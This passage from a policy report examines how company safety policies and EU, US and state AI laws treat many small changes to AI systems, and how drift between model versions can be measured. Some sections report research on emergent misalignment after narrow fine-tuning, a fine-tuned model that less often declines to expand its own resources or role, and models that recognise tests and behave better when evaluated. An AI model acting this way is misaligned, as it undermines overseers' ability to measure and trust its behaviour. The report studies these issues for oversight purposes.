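| Compared with | Last model to get a comprehensive assessment | All models with publicly analysed risks | Capability thresholds and existing safeguards report | Not specified |
| Counted | Effective compute; time | Capability or risk; time | Chance of reaching a threshold | Capabilities and performance |
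| Threshold | Fourfold; six months | "Significantly"; three to six months | "Plausible chance" | "Meaningful"; "material" |
| Reset | Comprehensive assessment | Any public risk analysis; the clock needs a Risk Report | New safeguards report | Not specified |
| Who decides | Anthropic's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with an internal advisory group | Google DeepMind |

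Companies have some reason to replace numbers with words, because effective compute is hard to measure and a sixfold increase is by itself a poor indicator of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But a number gives outsiders something to check, which matters because in all four columns the company makes the decision.

### How well Anthropic's reports kept up

Whether words and periodic reports are enough depends partly on how accurate the reports are. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published two reviews that can be used to check their accuracy for one of Anthropic's thresholds.

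The threshold for automated AI research is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration" that plausibly owes much to automation. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the normal pace. The normal pace includes the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

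Fixing that baseline in the past is a good idea. If each half-year's pace were compared only with that of the half-year before, a 10% speed-up each time would never look dramatic, even though the pace would double within four years.

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February, however. The July 2026 revision made clear that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. That reason is coherent. The board also has to approve such changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members. NASA's booster managers had no comparable check when they waived their own constraint. Still, the revision narrowed the threshold shortly before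 the company had to report on it.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

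The public sentence was defensible, but nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of the February report in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards.

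The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Most of the team concluded that improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other plausible assumptions about task difficulty. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

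The result of the comparison depended on which versions it included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding recent internal models made that argument hard to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9. Anthropic's staff can use a model to build the next one well before the public sees either, so a trigger tied to public releases starts the count late.

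If the pace of progress really has doubled, six months now bring about as much progress as a year did before October 2025, so a fixed reporting interval allows more change than it used to. To allow no more change between full assessments than it did then, Anthropic would have to return to roughly the three-month interval it started with. The current policy permits this but does not require it.

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's securities filing of 10 November, which based the decision on the general pace of the company's progress and its expectations for later models, not on anything current models had done. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner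 notes that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An assessor who checks only whether the latest model has crossed the threshold can miss a change that is visible across successive models.

The distinction could also affect whether outside review is required. The policy requires it for a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic therefore gave METR access voluntarily, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. A company-wide finding about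 future models does not clearly make any existing model "highly capable". On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met its most serious threshold and still not be required to get an outside review until it concludes that a particular model has crossed it too.

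## What laws say about repeated modification of AI

Companies can rewrite a voluntary policy when its trigger becomes inconvenient. A legislature can partly solve this problem by putting the trigger in a statute and giving an authority the power to enforce it. But the main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York refer to a modification or a modified version without specifying how to treat a long series of modifications. US medical device law handles such a series better, because the regulator can approve it in advance.

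### One change or the resulting system

The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on *providers* of *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. It must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Under the 2024 wording of *Article 43*, given in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification.

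The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify the intended purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed".

The definition refers to "a change", in the singular, which suggests that a provider may judge each update alone. But its wording about the system's purpose suggests the opposite, because the comparison is with the purpose that was assessed, not the purpose just before the latest update. Suppose a provider has its hiring tool assessed for entry-level shop jobs, then extends it to supervisors, store managers, and finally head-office staff. Each extension is modest, but the last leaves the tool far from its assessed purpose, and the provider can't easily defend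 it as a small addition to the previous extension.

It is still uncertain how far a system's purpose has to change before the change counts as substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper by Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, considers a similar case in which a company extends a hiring tool to all its advertised jobs. A shift from one high-risk use listed in the Act to another is probably substantial, but the paper finds the answer less clear when the purpose expands within a single listed use.

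For compliance, the outcome depends almost entirely on how "affected" is interpreted. The broadest reading includes any effect. Recital 128, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties itself, supports this reading. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Such a low threshold would leave little room for small changes to accumulate without a reassessment, but providers would be reassessing their systems constantly.

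On a narrow reading, a change affects compliance only if the system stops complying. The provider judges the updated system against fixed requirements, so the update that makes it noncompliant triggers a reassessment, however small that update is. This would work well for a series of small updates if the one that ended compliance were easy to identify. But the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not a particular percentage, so two honest engineers could disagree about which update it was.

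Regulators will probably settle somewhere in between. CERRE suggests that official guidance should ask whether a change *significantly* affects the system's performance, or properties such as bias and robustness. This test is more workable than either extreme, but it brings back the problem of accumulation. In one of the paper's examples, an employer periodically retrains its hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the model's performance across demographic groups. Suppose the model's accuracy differed by 2 percentage points between two groups when the provider assessed it, and each monthly retraining widens the gap by half a point. No single retraining has a significant effect, but after a year the gap is 8 points.

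The remedy would be to state what the modified system is compared with. The paper's proposed test for new functions already compares the risks with those of "the original system". Its tests for performance and bias don't specify a comparison, and adding the same words there would cover the retraining example.

The EU's general guide to product rules, known as the Blue Guide, offers some support for comparing an updated system with its original risk assessment. As CERRE summarises it, a modification is substantial if it takes a product outside that assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. Comparing each update only with the previous version would be hard to reconcile with the guide. Still, unlike the US aviation rule, neither the Act's definition nor the recital explicitly requires providers to add up earlier changes.

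### Who notices a series

A new conformity assessment acts as the reset, and it is demanding on paper. However, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. The provider also makes the first decision about whether a modification is substantial. National authorities can investigate afterwards, but only if they suspect a problem.

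The record of changes may also be scattered across companies. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version, but CERRE finds no direct duty to tell the original provider. If three companies alter a system in turn, each may know only its own changes and perhaps those of the company before it.

Interactions between systems are harder still. CERRE describes a hospital with four separately assessed AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk, and the others use its output, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthesia, set alarm thresholds on the ward and allocate beds. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The system's assessment had allowed for such an update, so this is not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score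 now means something different, and the unchanged ward system may raise the alarm too late for some patients. No single system has been substantially modified, and the Act does not make clear who should reassess the combination.

CERRE's paper addresses accumulation most directly through a periodic check of whether a series of updates, each too small to count as a substantial modification, together amount to one. CERRE presents this as an option for the Commission to consider and warns that it would create extra work, though it would not affect everyday updates. To be useful, the check would have to compare the current system with the last version that had a full conformity assessment, not with the version at the previous check.

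The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Act sets no deadline for these, though it sets one of August 2027 for guidelines on how it fits with other product laws. In June 2026, CERRE still described the modification guidelines as forthcoming. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published that May, cover which systems are high-risk.

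### Changes approved in advance

A change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. Article 43 explicitly applies this rule to systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A broad description may be harmless if the assessment tests the whole range of changes it covers, but a vague one could let a system keep changing for years without reassessment.

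US law has a more developed version of the same idea. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes, such as retraining on new data or supporting another make of scanner
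- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with criteria the update has to meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change affects another and what all of them would do together

The last part is unusual because the manufacturer has to consider the combined effect of the changes before making the first one. The guidance also asks the manufacturer to compare the device with each change against the unmodified device. The planned changes must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test and must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary comparison with the last cleared version.

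The FDA does not cap the number of updates under a plan, so the limits on repeated updates come mainly from the plan's acceptance criteria. Suppose a program detects 90% of strokes in brain scans, and its plan requires every retrained version to detect at least 88%. Even after twenty updates, the program would still detect at least 88%, barring errors in the tests. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to 2 points worse than the one in use, five updates could lower detection to 80%. Both criteria allow the first update to lose 2 points, so an FDA reviewer has to notice whether the loss is measured from the original version or from the one in use.

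When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with one that has a change control plan, Congress also requires the comparison to use the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. This prevents one form of predicate creep, because changes that the FDA has not reviewed individually can't become the starting point for the next device.

The main difference from the AI Act is that an FDA reviewer must approve the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the provider of an AI hiring tool in the EU normally both writes and assesses its own plan.

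### Systems with no assessed version

The AI Act's trigger relies on an earlier assessment, which many systems will not have for years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

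A system that is on the market before the relevant date can stay exempt from the high-risk rules until its design undergoes "significant changes". A provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the requirements. This exemption resembles the treatment of old aircraft designs and creates a similar incentive to keep each later change small.

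The amending law does not specify whether small changes add up. The operative text refers to "significant changes" in the plural and counts them from the date the rules start to apply, so an authority could reasonably compare the current design with the design on that date. An explanatory recital is less helpful because it protects a system whose design "remains unchanged" and ends the protection after "any significant change", but does not address a system that has had many insignificant changes.

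Another recital, in the original Act, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This does not resolve the difficulty, because the definition of a substantial modification depends on what the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and these systems never had one. The provider would have to reconstruct the old version from its own records, if it kept them.

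Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities using them, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone has changed the design. Private employers and banks have no such deadline, so a tool that a bank bought in 2027 could in principle remain exempt for as long as nobody finds a significant change.

The law has a different gap for general-purpose assistants. A company might license a chatbot for all its staff, and the personnel department might use it first to summarise CVs and later to compare candidates, and eventually follow its ranking. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the assistant's intended purpose to hiring. But CERRE points out that everyday use by staff can lead a system to support high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. The software may be identical throughout, and there is no assessed purpose to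 compare the current use with. Agents make this worse because they may enter a high-risk area on their own while carrying out a broader task. CERRE wants guidance on both cases.

### A third of the original training compute

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever its use. Many companies take a model from a developer such as Meta or Mistral and train it further. If each counted as the provider of a new model, thousands of small firms would have to document models they had barely altered. In July 2025 the Commission therefore issued guidelines on when a company that modifies a model, or *downstream modifier*, becomes a provider. The guidelines are not binding, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes, but they indicate how regulators are likely to interpret the Act.

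The basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission uses computing power as an indicative criterion. A downstream modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

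The criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification" and includes no rule for adding up several. Suppose a company modifies a model three times, each time using 20% of the original training compute. Whether it meets the criterion may depend on whether the modifications are counted separately or together.

| Modification | Share of original compute, alone | Running total | Share of all compute used so far |
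|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40%: provider | 16.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 14.3% |

Only the running total exceeds a third. In the last column, the company treats each modified version as the "original" for the next modification, so the base grows and the same amount of work is a smaller fraction of it each time. That reading is especially tempting when a different company makes each modification, since each can regard the model it received as the original. Under the guidelines' basic test, a regulator could still find a significant change overall, but someone would have to compare the final model with the first one.

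The guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the first large training run as part of one life cycle, so later training does not create a new model. The developer's duties continue throughout, and for models with systemic risk they include assessing and reducing that risk. This avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model, but the developer still has to decide when its last risk assessment is out of date.

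Adding up the compute used across modifications would close one gap but leave a larger one, because some modifications improve a model with little or no training compute. Thirty of the post-training improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, each using under 1% of the original training compute, could together stay below the Commission's threshold of one third. Better prompts and new tools may use no training compute at all. The Commission chose compute because companies can measure it easily. Its threshold works best for excluding minor work from the Act's paperwork and is a poor guide to whether a model has become more dangerous.

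The criterion also matters less for a model used only inside a company. Under a recital in the Act, such a model is generally exempt if it poses no systemic risk, does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a service for others. CERRE points out that a back-office model can gradually come to support a service for customers, which would end the exemption without any change to the model.

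### Adding a check of consequences

Another way to deal with dangerous changes that take little compute is to ask what they might cause. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with *consequence scanning*, a structured look at whether a modification introduces or increases a risk. Hacker is a legal scholar at the European University Viadrina, and Holweg studies operations management at Oxford.

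Hacker and Holweg's examples show why compute alone is not enough to judge a modification. In one, a factory connects a language model to its maintenance documents without changing the model. If the documents are out of date, the model's answers could endanger workers. In another, an insurer builds a chatbot on its historical data to assess who is eligible for car insurance, and the chatbot reproduces past discrimination. By contrast, a company might use a lot of compute to teach a model to write better birthday poems, which poses little risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that duties should grow with both the extent of a modification and the likelihood and severity of harm.

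They also want to borrow an engineering method, *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and how easy they are to detect. This could help with a series of changes because the team could update the same list as the system changes. A failure that was rare and easy to detect in the first version might be common and hard to detect by the tenth.

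However, the result of a scan of consequences depends on which version of the system the update is compared with. If the insurer compares each of twenty updates only with the version before it, it may find hardly any added risk each time and miss how much the risk has grown in total. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model so that people can rerun a harmful request on it and see whether the fault came from the original or a later modification. They propose this mainly to divide responsibility between companies, but it would also let a modifier test the combined effect of all its changes. They also suggest a public database of models and modifications, which could help when several companies have worked on the same model.

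The weakness of consequence scanning is that it relies on judgement, which would normally come from the company that wants to release the update. A compute threshold is crude, but a regulator can check the calculation. Using both is sensible, provided that a low compute figure does not excuse a company from the scan.

### When a model report needs updating

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed trigger for models with systemic risk. Independent experts drew up the voluntary code and published it in July 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For each model, signatories give the Commission's AI Office a *model report* that describes the model, its risks and why the signatory considers those risks acceptable.

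A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
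- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable

This covers most of the ways an AI system can change, including changes around the model and in its surroundings. Each report must also describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for. A signatory making a deliberate change that calls for an update must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the change.

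The code can catch an accumulation of small changes because its test is whether the justification for accepting the model still holds. If a model was acceptable because it could not help a novice build a weapon, and ten small updates together give it that ability, the justification has failed even though no single update was material. The code's examples are less clear because they refer to capabilities that "have changed" materially without specifying since when. A signatory could compare the model with last month's version and find no material change. The more natural reading is to compare it with the version in the report, but the code does not make this explicit.

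The code also requires signatories to send an updated report for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report, though any change at all seems to remove it. Another covers a model that will be replaced by a more capable one within a month.

A further exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It is the most open to chaining, since a developer could declare each version as safe as the one before. To limit this, the code requires the reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code appeared, so a version that relied on the exception can't serve as the reference for the next. This is one of the few places in AI regulation where the drafters appear to have addressed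 such chains.

### California, New York and Congress

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then modifies it three times, using 1 × 10²⁵ operations each time, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Nothing resets the total, but it determines only whether the law applies, not when a covered model needs a new assessment.

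The law requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It sets no threshold for "substantially" and does not specify which existing version to compare against. Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

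This leaves the choice to the company but makes it public. A developer could commit to measuring changes from the last version that had a transparency report, and Californian officials could enforce that commitment, because the law penalises large developers that do not follow their own frameworks. Another developer could choose to compare each version with its predecessor, and the law would not clearly forbid it. Large developers must also review their frameworks every year, which gives them a regular chance to notice a poor rule but does not oblige them to replace it.

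The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to have a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model, and to review the protocol annually to account for changes in their models' capabilities. An annual review can cover a year of small changes at once, but this one covered the protocol and did not require developers to reassess each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that largely follow California's law, so New York has the same uncertainty as California about what counts as a substantially modified version.

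Bills on frontier AI were also pending in the US Congress in December 2026. If Congress makes testing or approval a condition of release, how the law treats accumulated change will depend on whether an updated model counts as a new release and which earlier version the regulator compares it with. A law that covered only "new" models would let a developer keep updating an approved one, much as aircraft manufacturers could keep amending an old type certificate before 2000.

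## Measuring how far a model has moved

A rule that counts accumulated change needs a way to measure it. The four main candidates are the computing power developers spend on modifications, the change in the model's capability scores, how often the old and new versions give the same answers, and the share of the safety case's evidence that still applies. Their results can differ widely for the same update.

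### Training compute

The EU's one-third threshold uses training compute, and the first company policies used effective compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the appeal of training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as the company renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Training compute is also easy to add up, but it measures total change rather than net change, because a developer who retrains a model to undo an earlier update adds to the total.

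However, large changes can take very little compute. An extreme example is *distillation*, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics test, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7% despite using nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only about 29 times as many parameters, so the compute figure presumably leaves out the small model's original training. A reassessment trigger should leave that out as well, because it is meant to measure how much the developer has added since the reference version.

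A little training can also damage a model's behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to coding. About 20% of its answers to one set of these questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that it takes about 6,000 training examples. A threshold set at a third of the original training compute would not detect such a small training run.

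A model can also change without further training if it is given more computing power per answer. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of computing power per answer. The weights were identical, but the higher level shifted the balance between its coding and reasoning scores by 7.8 percentage points towards reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute per answer. This sum would change with reasoning effort, but not with a looser safety filter or permission to send emails.

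Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute as one of several possible proxies for behavioural change, along with cost, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. They want researchers to test a proxy before regulators rely on it. Researchers would apply one common modification method at different strengths to several models and check whether the proxy predicts the measured change. The paper also notes that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them, so the same compute can produce very different amounts of change depending on the aim.

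### Capability profiles

The alternative is to measure what the model can do. Suppose a developer scores the reference version on n capabilities, with results r₁ to rₙ, and the altered version on the same capabilities, with results a₁ to aₙ. The two distances that Pacchiardi and colleagues compare are then the *L1 distance*, or sum of the absolute differences,

L1 = |a₁ − r₁| + |a₂ − r₂| + … + |aₙ − rₙ|

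and the *L-infinity distance*, or largest single difference:

L∞ = max(|a₁ − r₁|, |a₂ − r₂|, …, |aₙ − rₙ|)

They prefer L1 because the L1 distances of successive updates add up exactly to the L1 distance between the first version and the last, provided the updates affect different capabilities or always move a given capability in the same direction. L-infinity and the ordinary straight-line distance (L2, the square root of the sum of the squared differences) do not have this property.

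Suppose that four updates each raise a different capability by 0.5, and that a distance above 1.5 from the reference version triggers a reassessment.

| Update | Largest difference (L∞) | Straight-line distance (L2) | Sum of differences (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.0: reassessment |

Only L1 passes the threshold, at the fourth update. The choice of distance matters here because the changes are spread across different capabilities. If all four updates had raised the same capability, all three distances would have reached 2.0.

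The result depends on which capabilities the developer scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four from a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025): attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. These were chosen from a list of 14 as the most relevant to whether a model is general-purpose. They are an odd choice for judging safety because they leave out planning and the ability to model other people's minds, which could both help a model scheme. A developer could add those two, but closely related capabilities tend to improve together, so the sum may count one improvement several times.

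L1 also ignores direction, so a loss of 0.5 counts as much as a gain of 0.5. This makes it better for judging whether an altered model is a different model, which is what Pacchiardi and colleagues asked, than for judging whether the model has become more dangerous.

### Agreement on individual answers

Two versions with the same score can get different questions right. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put the same 2,000 exam questions to successive versions of two small models, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. But the chance of a right answer changed by more than the estimated measurement error on at least a fifth of the questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, and it fell nearly as often as it rose. Llama 3.1 had got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law. (The number of declines in the Qwen pair was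 within the range that a check for chance results produced, so that part of the finding is less certain.)

*CAPA*, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, condenses this kind of comparison into one number. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it to compare different models, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider using it to compare versions of one model. It works on multiple-choice questions and uses the probability that each version gives to every option. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two versions' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, A. If E is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate, then

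CAPA = (A − E) / (1 − E)

To find E, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probabilities that the two versions give to the correct option. If every question has k options,

E = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1)

A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and a negative value means less.

Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Suppose two versions each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, always assign full probability to the answers they choose, and choose the same answer 90% of the time. Two independent models with that accuracy would agree 81% of the time by chance, so CAPA is only 0.46. If both versions were right only half the time but still agreed on 90% of questions, chance agreement would be 33% and CAPA would be 0.85.

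An unaltered model can score below 1 on CAPA when compared with itself, which matters when CAPA is used to detect change. Suppose a model always gives 70% probability to the correct option and 10% to each of the three wrong ones. Compared with itself, its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 52%, so its CAPA is 0. A developer should therefore first calculate the reference version's CAPA with itself, then compare later versions' scores with that figure. Another option is to treat each version's chosen answer as certain, although Pacchiardi and colleagues report that this form of CAPA predicts later behaviour less well.

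Disagreement can also build up over several versions. If each of ten updates changes 5% of the answers, the last version may agree with the reference version on only half of them.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA because the AI Act's rules concern general ability, while CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. This dependence can be useful in a safety case, because the developer can choose questions about the hazard. But CAPA can miss a large gain in capability. If an updated model answers every question up to a certain difficulty as before but also solves much harder ones, the two versions may still agree on most of the test.

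### When one update undoes another

Suppose four updates alternately raise and lower a model's reasoning score by 0.5. The final L1 distance from the reference version is zero, but the four steps add up to 2.0, which is over the 1.5 threshold. The L1 distance no longer equals the sum of the steps because the updates moved the same capability in opposite directions.

Net change is the right figure to use if the developer reversed the change by restoring the stored weights and settings, because the system is then the reference version again and the old evidence applies. If the developer instead trained the model further until the score came back down, a net change of zero is much less reassuring. Cacioli's results show that many individual answers can change while the average hardly moves.

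Comparing answers can help settle the second case. If the current version agrees with the reference version about as well as the reference version agrees with itself, on questions that matter to the safety case, the developer can reasonably rely on net change. If it agrees much less, the developer should find out what has changed. Total change is most useful here for signalling when this check is due.

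### Behaviour that capability scores miss

A model can keep all its capabilities and still become more likely to misuse them. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave the details to future work.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that could supply such a profile. It tracks eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content, in a model before and after fine-tuning. It measures capability and coherence separately, so that a model that has only become confused does not count as misaligned. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles. A developer who tracked only the overall rate could therefore miss an update that made a model less sycophantic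 but more deceptive. The L1 distance would register both changes, though related behaviours can inflate it, as related capabilities can.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the measured change can also depend on whether the model's reasoning is switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on correct advice. One test checked whether the models declined options that would expand their own resources or role. The model trained on the partly harmful advice declined 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, a difference within the noise, and 30.4 points less often with reasoning off.

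A developer who tested such a model only with reasoning on would conclude it had barely moved, and might later turn reasoning down to save money. Kaplan induced this change deliberately in a small model, so ordinary updates may have a much smaller effect. The result is still a good reason to compare versions at every setting customers can use.

### Noise, saturated tests and models that recognise tests

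A distance between two versions means little unless the developer knows what distance the same test gives for two copies of one version. Kaplan calls this comparison a *null test* and uses it to calculate the smallest change that a set of questions would detect 80% of the time. For the test of self-interest, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points with reasoning on, but about 6.5 to 11 points with reasoning off or in a second model. For a test with 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so that test would probably miss a 5-point fall in refusals. Halving the smallest detectable change takes about four times as many questions.

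Random errors can add substantially to an L1 distance. Suppose a developer scores four capabilities, and noise alone gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 0.2. An unaltered model would show an average L1 distance of about 0.64 from itself. The total over three such comparisons would average 1.9, enough to trigger a reassessment in the earlier example even though nobody had changed the model. Repeating each question reduces this error and reveals changes that a single attempt misses. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

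Scores can also shift because the judge has changed, since developers often use another AI model to grade answers and that model gets updates too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer AI judges on student essays and found that grading severity shifted in every pair, in no consistent direction. To avoid mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the tested model, a developer can keep the reference version's answers and have the new judge grade them again.

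A test is *saturated* when it has become too easy to measure much further improvement. If a model scores 98%, even a large gain in ability can add only 2 points. Very hard questions can't measure a decline in a model that already fails them every time. In both of Cacioli's comparisons, more than half the questions were ones that both versions always got right or always got wrong. A developer can add questions of suitable difficulty, but must then run the reference version on them too.

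Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Comparing versions removes part of this problem, because the difference between two versions is still correct if both behave better under test by the same amount. The comparison fails if an update makes the model better at recognising tests. For example, if the share of harmful requests it refuses fell from 95% to 85% in ordinary use but stayed at 95% in testing, every distance based on the tests would be zero. Kaplan found at least as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, but could not rule the problem out.

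### How much of the old evidence still applies

An AI developer could adapt the FAA's test for a substantial change, which is based on how much of the old proof still applies. The developer would list everything that each piece of evidence in the safety case depends on, such as the model version, system prompt, tools, filters and expected users. After each update, the developer would mark the evidence that the change affected.

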